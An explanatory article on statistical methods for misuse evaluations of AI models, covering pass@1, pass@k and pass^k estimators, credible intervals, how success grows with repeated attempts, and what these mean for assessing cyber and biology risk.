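# Counting repeated attempts and multiple AI systems when measuring misuse risk

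## What misuse evaluations measure

A misuse evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence model could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or producing a dangerous virus. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run them too. "Misuse" has a fairly narrow meaning in this field. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, uses the word for cases where a user deliberately instructs a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. This excludes accidents and systems that act against their developers on their own initiative.

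If a model scores low on a set of dangerous tasks, its developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to do the harm and so needs no special safeguards. Shah and colleagues call this an inability case and warn that it can fail because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers did. Testers typically run one model in one setup a fixed number of times. A determined person can run it again, reword the request, switch to another model or add ordinary software tools. Whether a reassuring test result still holds for that person depends a good deal on how evaluators count the extra attempts.

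### From a test score to a risk

A capability score covers only part of a risk estimate. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) splits risk assessment into three steps: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. Choosing what to test identifies the hazard. The score then helps estimate frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. Frequency also depends on whether the tool saves attackers money, lets them go after many targets at once, requires little skill, and gets past existing defences. The consequences depend on who adopts the tool and whether it makes new attacks possible or only speeds up old ones.

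The steps can change the conclusion about risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda put 100 everyday technical questions an attacker might ask to three leading models of the time. The models complied about 90% of the time and answered correctly about half the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because the help mostly sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill. The models and the rating are now out of date, but the reasoning still applies.

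Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use a similar scheme in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* to estimate yearly economic damage from four factors: how many actors carry out a type of attack, how many attacks each launches per year, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Benchmark scores don't measure any of these directly, so they asked cybersecurity experts, and language models playing experts, to estimate each factor from the scores. The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of nine scenarios. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right given how heavily the figures depend on these estimates.

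### Uplift and threat actors

Each of those estimates needs a baseline. Misuse uplift is how much more harm an actor could do with an AI system than with the available alternatives, such as a search engine, a textbook or existing hacking tools. A model that answers a dangerous question perfectly provides little uplift if the answer is the first search result. Murray and colleagues distinguish uplift in an attack's chance of success, the number of attacks an actor can launch, and the value of the targets the actor can reach.

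Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI as uplift, AISI ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the concept is too poorly defined to measure. That criticism is fair when applied to a single uplift number, but weaker when a study states the actor, the task and what the AI is compared with.

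How useful a model is for causing harm depends on the threat actor, meaning the person or group who might try to cause it. Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale for cyber operations, from OC1, amateur attempts, to OC5, the top-priority operations of institutions with strong cyber capabilities. Someone at the bottom of the scale might make a handful of attempts with a public chatbot and fail to recognise a working result. A well-funded team can pay for thousands of runs, write its own software around the model and check every output against a copy of the target. A single evaluation score for both leaves out most of the difference between them.

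### The parts of a test

A task is a single problem with defined inputs and success criterion. An attempt is one complete run at a task, with nothing carried over from earlier runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls an attempt a trial and recommends running several because a model's output varies from run to run.

A system makes the attempt. It consists of a model, its prompt, its tools and the program that runs it, called the scaffold. The scaffold passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results, keeps a memory and repeats the cycle until the work ends. Two systems with the same model can achieve very different results. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that the scaffold in a benchmark is only one of the configurations an attacker might use, and that attackers may build better ones. An actor's pool is the set of systems that actor could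 use. An amateur's pool may hold two or three public chatbots, while a skilled team can add models that it downloads and modifies.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into drawing out a system's full ability. They refine the prompt, have the model reason more before answering, supply better tools, and sometimes switch off safeguards that would make the model refuse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, addresses elicitation in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance warns that too little elicitation hides abilities the model has. It also warns that tuning the setup on the tasks used for the final score can inflate the result, so it tells evaluators to use separate tasks for tuning and scoring. It notes that averaging repeated attempts, or asking whether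 any of them succeeded, changes what the evaluation measures.

The last part is the verifier, which is how the actor finds out that an attempt has succeeded. It could be a software test, a captured password or a laboratory experiment. Evaluators have a similar tool, the grader that scores each attempt, but an attacker may have nothing like it.

### Two kinds of cyber task

Most measurements of repeated attempts come from cybersecurity, because a machine can check whether an attempt there succeeded. A common task is the capture-the-flag puzzle, which began as a competition format for people. The player must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The contest in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) had 17 new puzzles in categories such as forensics, cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what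 a program does without its source code) and attacks on websites. Comparing the player's text with the flag shows whether the attempt succeeded, and the attacker learns the result at the same time as the evaluator.

The other kind uses real software. The system must find a flaw that nobody planted, or take a known flaw and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software's makers never allowed. In ExploitBench, one of the tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model receives a known vulnerability and has to build a complete exploit. An attacker with a copy of the software can run the exploit to see whether it works. When a search for unknown flaws finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because there may have been nothing to find.

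AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. These omissions matter a lot for counting attempts, because a failed attempt in such a range uses up only computing time.

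### Automated tests and human trials

The automated tests described so far measure what a system can do when it works alone, and a program usually scores them. In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give both groups the same tasks, and compare how they do. This measures uplift itself, at least for those people and those tasks.

Trials with human participants and tests of AI agents can give very different results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted a set of hacking challenges, and half of the participants had AI tools. Differences between the groups in completing whole attacks were mostly too small to be statistically significant, and nearly everyone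 failed the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, a scaffold that lets Anthropic's models run commands by themselves, on the same challenges. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge. The models were newer and also acted directly instead of advising a person through a chat window, so the two studies cannot show how much each change contributed. Either way, anyone relying on the trial alone would have had a badly outdated picture within months.

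Biology shows the same gap. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to several models were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems as novices with only the internet. Yet the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices weren't getting the full benefit of the models' ability. In a physical laboratory, the advantage largely disappeared. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices for eight weeks and found that 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without. With so few completions, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. A later pooled analysis by the same team put the likely effect at about a 1.4-fold increase in success, with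 a range that included no effect.

Both biology studies let participants move between models, and the laboratory trial allowed unlimited attempts at each task, so a human trial can already include retrying and switching. But it cannot easily show how much each contributed, and repeating a trial of 153 people a hundred times is impractical. It is also hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that people in that group may encounter AI through search engines or use it after hours. Automated tests can easily repeat an attempt under fixed conditions, so most of the evidence on repetition comes from them.

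### A model that fails 29 times in 30

If an evaluator gives a model the same harmful task thirty times and the model succeeds once, its score is about 3%. An actor who can keep trying may need only one success, so a low score doesn't mean the actor would be stopped.

A model with a one-in-thirty chance of completing a harmful task will very likely fail if the actor gets only one try. An intruder on a live network may be limited to one try, because a clumsy first move can alert the defenders. But an actor working on a private copy of the software can start over at will. If each attempt has the same one-in-thirty chance, independent of the others, the same model gives the actor about a 64% chance of at least one success in thirty attempts and about 97% in a hundred.

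That calculation assumes that the actor can recognise the success. This is easy when the goal is a flag or a working exploit, because the actor can run each attempt and keep the one that works. It is harder to identify the one sound laboratory plan among thirty if each takes weeks to try. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the laboratory trial and found that, of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials for one task, 27 were still using the wrong ones in their final attempt, often after wrong advice from a model, and four more used the wrong method. They had unlimited attempts but did not find the error. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the same trial might have a different result today.

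The actor may also have access to other models. A second model might solve the task on its first attempt, and then the 3% figure would hardly matter. But if the two models share a weakness, the second might fail in the same place, and having more models would help the actor little.

Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt solves a task. Pass@k is the average chance that at least one of k attempts by the same system solves a task, where the evaluator chooses k. Union coverage is the share of tasks that at least one system in a pool solves when each system gets a stated number of attempts.

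Published results already mix success in at least one of several attempts with the success rate for a single attempt. AISI described Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as the first to solve the cyber range The Last Ones from start to finish. That description requires only one success, and the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, a single-attempt rate of 30%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that on a harder range, these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. For each of those models, the two measures give the same result in the runs observed. What an actor could do to that network would then depend almost entirely on which of the models they could use.

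## Success in one attempt and success within k attempts

Pass@1 and pass@k both depend on p, the chance that one attempt by a given system solves a given task. Each task in a test has its own p, and pass@1 is the average of p over the tasks. The chance that k attempts at a task all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of this chance of success over the tasks. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more or less likely. This is reasonable when each attempt is a fresh run of the same system on the same task.

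Evaluators don't know p, so they run the system n times on each task and count the successes, c. They estimate pass@1 by averaging c/n across tasks. Pass@k takes more care to estimate, because the simplest method gives values that are too low.

### Estimating pass@k

The standard method for measuring success within k attempts comes from research on models that write code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model, and tested it on 164 programming problems with automatic checks. Earlier researchers had generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them worked. This gives a noisy estimate because each problem provides only one yes-or-no result. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 programs per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k, the probability that at least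 one of k programs works, for every k up to 100.

Their estimator works by counting groups. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Of the n attempts, n − c failed, so C(n − c, k) of the possible groups contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If fewer than k attempts failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true value over many repetitions of the whole test. Any group chosen before the test consists of k independent attempts, so it contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^k. The average share of all-failure groups is therefore also (1 − p)^k, and overlap between groups doesn't change this average.

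Suppose a system succeeds in two of ten attempts and the evaluator wants pass@5. Of the 252 possible groups of five attempts, 56 contain only failures, so the estimator gives 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed success rate into the formula, as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is simpler but gives a lower figure of 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67.

The shortcut's answer of 0.67 is correct if p is exactly 20%, but the evaluator only knows that two attempts out of ten succeeded. If p is 20% and the evaluator repeats the ten-attempt test many times, c will sometimes be zero or one and sometimes four or five. Over those repeated tests, the shortcut averages 0.59, well under the true 0.67, while the estimator of Chen and colleagues averages 0.67. Both methods give zero when no attempt succeeds, which happens in about one test in nine. The estimator of Chen and colleagues makes up for those tests by giving a higher figure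 than the shortcut when there are two successes.

Chen and colleagues explain that the error arises because the shortcut in effect draws k attempts from the n with replacement, so the same failure can come up twice. The error doesn't fully disappear even when n is more than five times k, and a system can seem to improve just because the evaluator ran it more often. In a misuse evaluation, the error makes a system look safer than it is.

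The estimator needs at least k attempts per task. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives this from Kolmogorov's theorem that n yes-or-no results allow unbiased estimates only of polynomials in p of degree n or less, since pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. An evaluator who has ten attempts per task and wants pass@100 must fit a model of the success rates and extrapolate, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Even with exactly k attempts, the estimate is noisy because each task scores either 0 or 1. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) treats two to four times k attempts as stable enough.

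Two mistakes can distort the result even with enough runs. The first, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises, is setting n to the number of test cases that one program faces. One program run against ten test cases still counts as one attempt. The second is computing pass@100 from runs at a temperature tuned for single attempts. Temperature controls how varied a model's output is. For one of the smaller models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps when only one of many attempts has to succeed. An evaluator who makes this second mistake will probably understate what a patient actor could get out of the system.

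### The same average with different risks

Two models can both have a pass@1 of 10% but benefit differently from repeated attempts. Model A has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so within twenty attempts it solves 88% of tasks on average. Model B always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so it still solves 10% no matter how many attempts the actor makes.

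Real systems fall somewhere between these. Chen and colleagues show three of their programming problems, which Codex had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of solving per attempt, an average of 36%. Putting that average into the formula gives a pass@10 of 99%, but calculating pass@10 for each problem and then averaging gives 63%, because ten attempts barely help with the hardest problem. Evaluators therefore have to compute pass@k for each task before averaging. If they start from the overall success rate, they overstate pass@k whenever tasks differ in difficulty. For the same reason, readers can't calculate pass@k from a published pass@1 alone.

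Codex's overall results also show that the chance of success varies between problems. It solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. If each attempt had had a 28.8% chance of success on every problem, Codex would have solved practically all of them within a hundred attempts.

A gain in pass@1 can also leave pass@k almost unchanged. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, tested a Qwen model on about 500 simulated business tasks, before and after further training. The training raised pass@1 by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. By pass@5 the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 they were almost the same. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do. If the tasks had been attacks,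 the training would have helped an actor with one attempt much more than an actor with twenty.

### Reliability: pass^k

A company that uses AI agents for customer-service work, such as changing orders and booking flights, needs them to get the same request right every time, not just once. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested agents on this kind of work in *τ-bench* and introduced pass^k, the average chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. For one task this is p^k, and the unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes.

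GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, had a pass@1 of about 61% on the shop tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. That was a poor result for a shop, but pass^8 would have been only about 2% if the model had had a 61% chance of success on every task. It must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and much less often on others. For a given pass@1, uneven difficulty lowers pass@k and raises pass^k.

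| Measure | Value for one task | Estimate from c successes in n attempts | What it is for | Model A, k = 20 | Model B, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | p | c/n | The typical result of a single try | 10% | 10% |
| pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) | The best result of a persistent actor | 88% | 10% |
| pass^k | p^k | C(c, k) / C(n, k) | Dependability | Almost 0% | 10% |

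For misuse, pass@1 is the better fit when an intruder is on a live network, and pass@k when someone is working on a private copy of the software. Pass^k is relevant less often, but it would matter for an actor who has to repeat an operation many times without a single failure.

Pass^k is more useful for analysing defences. An actor who needs one success fails only if the defence holds on every attempt, so the actor's pass@k is one minus the defence's pass^k. A safeguard that has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, has a 37% chance of stopping a hundred in a row.

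### One chosen target or any of many

Pass@k describes an actor who has picked a target and keeps trying, such as a spy service that wants the files of one particular ministry. The service's chance of succeeding within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is its chance of succeeding in one attempt on that ministry. This p may be very different from the average for the test.

A criminal gang may not care which company it breaks into. With m targets, k attempts at each, and chances p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₘ, the gang fails only if every attempt at every target fails. Its chance of at least one success is

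1 − (1 − p₁)^k × (1 − p₂)^k × … × (1 − pₘ)^k.

If a system has a 1% chance per attempt of breaking into each of a hundred companies, the gang has a 63% chance of getting into at least one by trying each company once. The pass@1 for those companies is 1% and pass@20 is 18%, because both describe the average target. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) proves that, for several different agents each working on the same task, one minus the product of their observed failure rates is an unbiased estimate of the chance that at least one succeeds. The same algebra works for one system with several targets, as long as the evaluator tests each target with separate runs.

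The spread of difficulty matters much less to the gang. Suppose it tries twenty companies once each, picking them at random from a large population in which its chances are distributed as in the test. It has an 88% chance of at least one success with either model, because each new company has a one-in-ten chance of being one that Model B always beats. Pass@1 is therefore enough to calculate the risk from this gang. Putting the overall average into the formula is correct here, although it was a mistake for a fixed target, against which Model B's nineteen further attempts would add nothing.

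This assumes that the targets are independent. If most of the companies run the same software with the same patch, a failure at one makes failure at the next more likely, and twenty companies may count as only two or three independent targets. It also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real targets, which is hard to establish. Still, an evaluator can state which kind of actor a score describes, and the difference between actors is large enough that the score is hard to use without that information.

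### Does a large k make anything look good?

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that people should rarely use pass@k. He compares an AI agent to a twenty-sided die that has to land on one particular face. The die succeeds on 5% of rolls, yet its pass@100 is 99.4%. Brooker calls the measure "exponentially forgiving" because some fairly small k can make almost anything look good. But a user who gets one good answer in ten tries concludes that the product is junk, and work with several steps is finished only when all of them succeed. Brooker therefore prefers pass^k.

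This seems right as a point about usefulness. Each failure takes up a customer's time, because they have to notice it and ask again, and pass@k doesn't count that time.

For risk, the example supports the opposite conclusion. If the right face opens a safe, a thief with a hundred rolls has a 99.4% chance of getting in, even though each roll has a 95% chance of failing. Brooker allows exceptions where tasks are simple, checking is reliable and no human is in the loop. The last two conditions hold for an actor who lets a program generate exploits overnight and run each one against a copy of the target.

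The gain from repeated attempts depends heavily on being able to check the results. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is the score of someone who can pick the best of k results with advance knowledge of the tests. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% with a hundred attempts and the tests to choose between them. When they instead submitted the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so only about a sixth of the gain remained without the tests. Brooker's objection still mostly applies, even for risk, when the actor has no good way to check results.

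Pass@k rises towards the share of tasks that the system can ever solve, so a large k does not make every system look good. Unlike a die, which has the same chance on every roll, a system has practically no chance on some tasks. Codex still left 30% of its problems unsolved after a hundred attempts at each. How quickly pass@k approaches its limit depends on how many tasks the system has only a very small chance of solving.

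An evaluator who can pick any k can make a weak system look alarming by choosing a large one. The value of k must therefore reflect how many attempts the actor could make given their money, time and risk of exposure. Even a program that guesses four-digit codes at random will eventually succeed, so a high pass@k shows misuse uplift only if it exceeds the success rate the actor could reach with the same resources, using older tools instead of AI.

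### When there are only a few attempts

Long tasks are expensive to run, so evaluators often attempt them ten times or fewer. If every attempt fails, the estimator gives a pass@k of zero for every k it can be used for. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the true chance of success may still be above zero, and that the usual formula for the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, also gives zero. The result makes the system look safe and the estimate look exact.

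Bayesian methods deal with this better. The evaluator starts with a prior, which sets out how plausible each value of p is before the test, and updates it with the results. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose reporting the resulting average with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. By default they use a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After c successes in n attempts, the average estimate of p is (c + 1)/(n + 2). Ten failures in a row then give an estimate of 8% instead of zero, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 28%.

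*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that an evaluator can turn such a distribution for p directly into error bars for the probability of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k). For the ten failures, the 95% interval for pass@20 runs from under 5% to over 99%, so ten failed attempts give almost no information about whether an actor with twenty attempts would succeed. Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones give an interval for pass@5 from 44% to 99%. The unbiased estimate is 92%, which would look more certain than it is if reported without the interval.

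With a uniform prior, the average estimate of pass@20 after ten failures is 65%. Nearly all of that comes from the prior, which treats a 50% chance of success as no less plausible than a 1% chance. That assumption is too pessimistic for a task that no model has ever solved. Hariri and colleagues also allow a prior built from an earlier model's results. In their simulations, a few such results improved early rankings of the updated models, but too many hindered the rankings once new results came in. Misuse evaluators should probably report the estimate under more than one prior.

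Hariri and colleagues recommend replacing pass@k altogether because its rankings of models are unstable. They ran models 80 times on each problem from four mathematics competitions and checked how soon each method reached the final ranking. On one competition, their method needed about 44 trials on average and the best version of pass@k needed about 70. But the final ranking was by average success over the 80 trials, which is pass@1, and with a uniform prior their method always ranks models exactly as pass@1 does. This is a good argument against using pass@k to decide which model is better on average, but it has little bearing on whether a persistent actor would succeed. Models A and B would tie under their method. The credible intervals their method provides are worth keeping, because even pass@1 is harder to estimate precisely than most score tables suggest. In a simulation with 30 questions,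 separating a model at 60.8% from one at 62.1% with about 95% confidence took 199 trials per question.

More attempts on the same tasks can't make up for having few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure for performance on tasks of that kind was 7.3. Many cyber evaluations have a few dozen tasks or fewer, so counting every run as a separate task would overstate how precisely their scores measure performance on attacks in general.

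In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) handle both problems by estimating how success chances vary across the whole set of tasks, so that each task's few results help to interpret the others. They tested the method on mathematics and science questions, using five attempts per question to predict pass^60 and the average of pass@1 to pass@60, and compared the predictions with estimates from 80 recorded attempts per question. The method's typical error was 5 to 7 percentage points on the two mathematics collections, compared with 13 to 15 for the shortcut that uses observed success rates. With thousands of science questions, the method's error fell to 1.4 points.

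For misuse, the tasks that are difficult to measure are those with very low success rates. If a task has a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, five attempts will all fail 97.5% of the time. Five attempts are therefore too few to reliably distinguish it from an impossible task, yet an actor with several hundred attempts would probably solve it. Any prediction for that actor depends on the assumed distribution of success rates across tasks. Tironi and colleagues recommend the ordinary unbiased estimator whenever each task has at least k attempts, and their model only when k is larger than the number of attempts or for calculating intervals. With 30 tasks and five attempts each, their 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 percentage points wide.

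## How success grows with more attempts

The chance of failing every attempt at a single task falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred. The average success rate across a benchmark usually improves much more slowly, because the system solves the easy tasks in the first few attempts. After that, the score can rise only through tasks on which a single attempt almost never works.

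Evaluators can rarely run as many attempts as a determined actor can. They measure how the success rate grows over the first attempts and have to judge whether it would keep rising with more attempts or level off.

### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave openly available models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each mathematics or programming problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of contest programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt.

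These models are long out of date, but the shape of the curves is still useful. Many scores rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in attempts. Brown and colleagues fitted most of the curves with a simple formula, log(pass@k) = a·k^b, where a and b are both negative. The fit was poor for one model writing formal proofs. The formula was no use for the eight Pythia models on contest programming, because they all still scored zero after 10,000 attempts per problem.

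### Why the average slows down

The fitted formula is a power law. If failure on each problem falls exponentially, it isn't obvious why the average failure rate should fall so much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed on the same data that failure on each problem does fall exponentially, and traced the slower fall in the average to how the problems vary in difficulty.

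After k attempts, the expected share of unsolved tasks is the average of (1 − p)^k, where p is each task's chance of success per attempt. By then, nearly all tasks with p far above 1/k are solved and nearly all tasks with p far below 1/k are unsolved, so further gains come mainly from tasks with p near 1/k. For example, most of the tasks newly solved between 100 and 1,000 attempts have a chance of between about 0.1% and 1% per attempt. The score rises faster at a given k when the benchmark contains more tasks with p near 1/k.

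The simplest case is a benchmark whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − p)^k is then 1/(k + 1), so 10% of tasks remain unsolved after nine attempts and 1% after 99. A single task with p = 50%, the average for this benchmark, would have only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of tasks with a success rate per attempt p near 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). Under mild conditions the reverse is also true, so a power law in the average implies this pattern among the hardest tasks. They state the result for the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is almost the same as the unsolved share once most tasks are solved. A smaller b means more very hard tasks and slower progress. With b = 0.3,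 each doubling of the attempts removes about 19% of the remaining failures once the power law holds.

The power law disappears if a benchmark has no such tail of very hard tasks. In one case that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, attempts eventually succeeded on every task, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. If some tasks are impossible, the score levels off at the share of tasks that are possible, whereas under a pure power law it would approach 100% with enough attempts.

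### GPT-5 and the apparent cap on FrontierMath

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for such a ceiling on FrontierMath, its benchmark of original maths problems that typically take a specialist several hours. If scores rose by a fixed amount with every doubling of attempts, as some earlier results suggested, a model would solve the whole benchmark given enough attempts. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI made 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the benchmark's main set.

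| Attempts per problem (k) | Problems solved | pass@k | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

The gain shrank by about one percentage point with each doubling. If that pattern continued, 64 attempts would add another half a point and further attempts would add nothing, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50%. Success also grew more slowly than it would if the failure rate followed a power law. Under a power law, each doubling would solve the same share of the problems that were still unsolved, but the first doubling solved 8% of them and the last solved 2.5%.

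As a check, Epoch AI picked ten unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 another hundred times on each. GPT-5 solved none of them. Epoch AI concluded that there were not many more problems GPT-5 could solve with a hundred more tries, but said the curve might still be growing very slowly without limit.

It then pooled all 127 of its runs, across every model, and found that together they had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that nothing else had solved, while ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, solved 14 such problems. ChatGPT Agent's score rose from 27% with one attempt to 49% with sixteen, and the last doubling still added four percentage points.

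To estimate a limit for the whole pool, Epoch AI started from the 57% and added seven percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and six for further runs of the other models, which gave 70%. It assumed that the extra problems solved would not overlap, which raises the estimate. The six points were also an assumption, based on ChatGPT Agent's curve, so the 70% is much less certain than the 57%.

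### What happened to the cap

The later evidence comes mostly from Tier 4, a smaller set of even harder problems. GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5, solved six of these (13%) in each of two runs and eight (17%) across both, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 98%. The same month, the model solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had yet solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. A model that solves nearly all of Tier 4 would almost certainly score well above 70% on the easier tiers.

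Epoch AI had claimed a limit only for the models of October 2025, and that claim may well have been right. But within a year, the limit had little bearing on what someone with access to the latest model could do. An evaluator who finds a similar plateau on a set of cyberattacks can say that more attempts with the same system probably won't help much. The plateau is no reason to think that the next system will be unable to carry out the remaining attacks.

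Some of the apparent cap also came from faults in the benchmark. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly scores zero every time, and the problem looks impossible. When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, but it allowed for 10% when it interpreted its results. The revision described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, released in June 2026, corrected 123 of the roughly 300 problems in those tiers and removed another five. GPT-5 had left 156 problems unsolved. Even if all 128 faulty problems were among them, GPT-5 had failed to solve at least 28 sound ones, so the faults could explain a large part of the plateau but not all of it.

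A cyber evaluation can have the same problem if a target is misconfigured so that nobody could break into it. Before treating a plateau as a limit on the model, evaluators should check that the unsolved tasks can be solved, for instance by having an expert complete them.

Scores are low again on newer benchmarks. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and requires proofs that a computer can check. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and four other AIs solved none. Repeated attempts raised Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000, according to the software company MindStudio. The three extra problems therefore took over ten times the $20,400 that the official run could have cost at most. That is expensive for an actor who needs one particular problem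 solved, but the earlier results on FrontierMath are a reason not to assume that the other 63 will stay unsolved for long.

### What a row of failures can rule out

Suppose an evaluator runs a system 30 times on a task and it never succeeds. To find the highest chance of success that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, the evaluator looks for the p that would make 30 failures in a row a 5% event:

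(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, which gives p = 9.5%.

At 9.5% per attempt, an actor with 100 attempts would have a 99.995% chance of succeeding at least once. So 30 failures are compatible with a task the system can never do, but also with one that an actor who keeps trying is almost certain to complete. Unlike a Bayesian interval, the 9.5% limit needs no prior. For more than about 20 failures, dividing 3 by the number of failures approximates this limit well.

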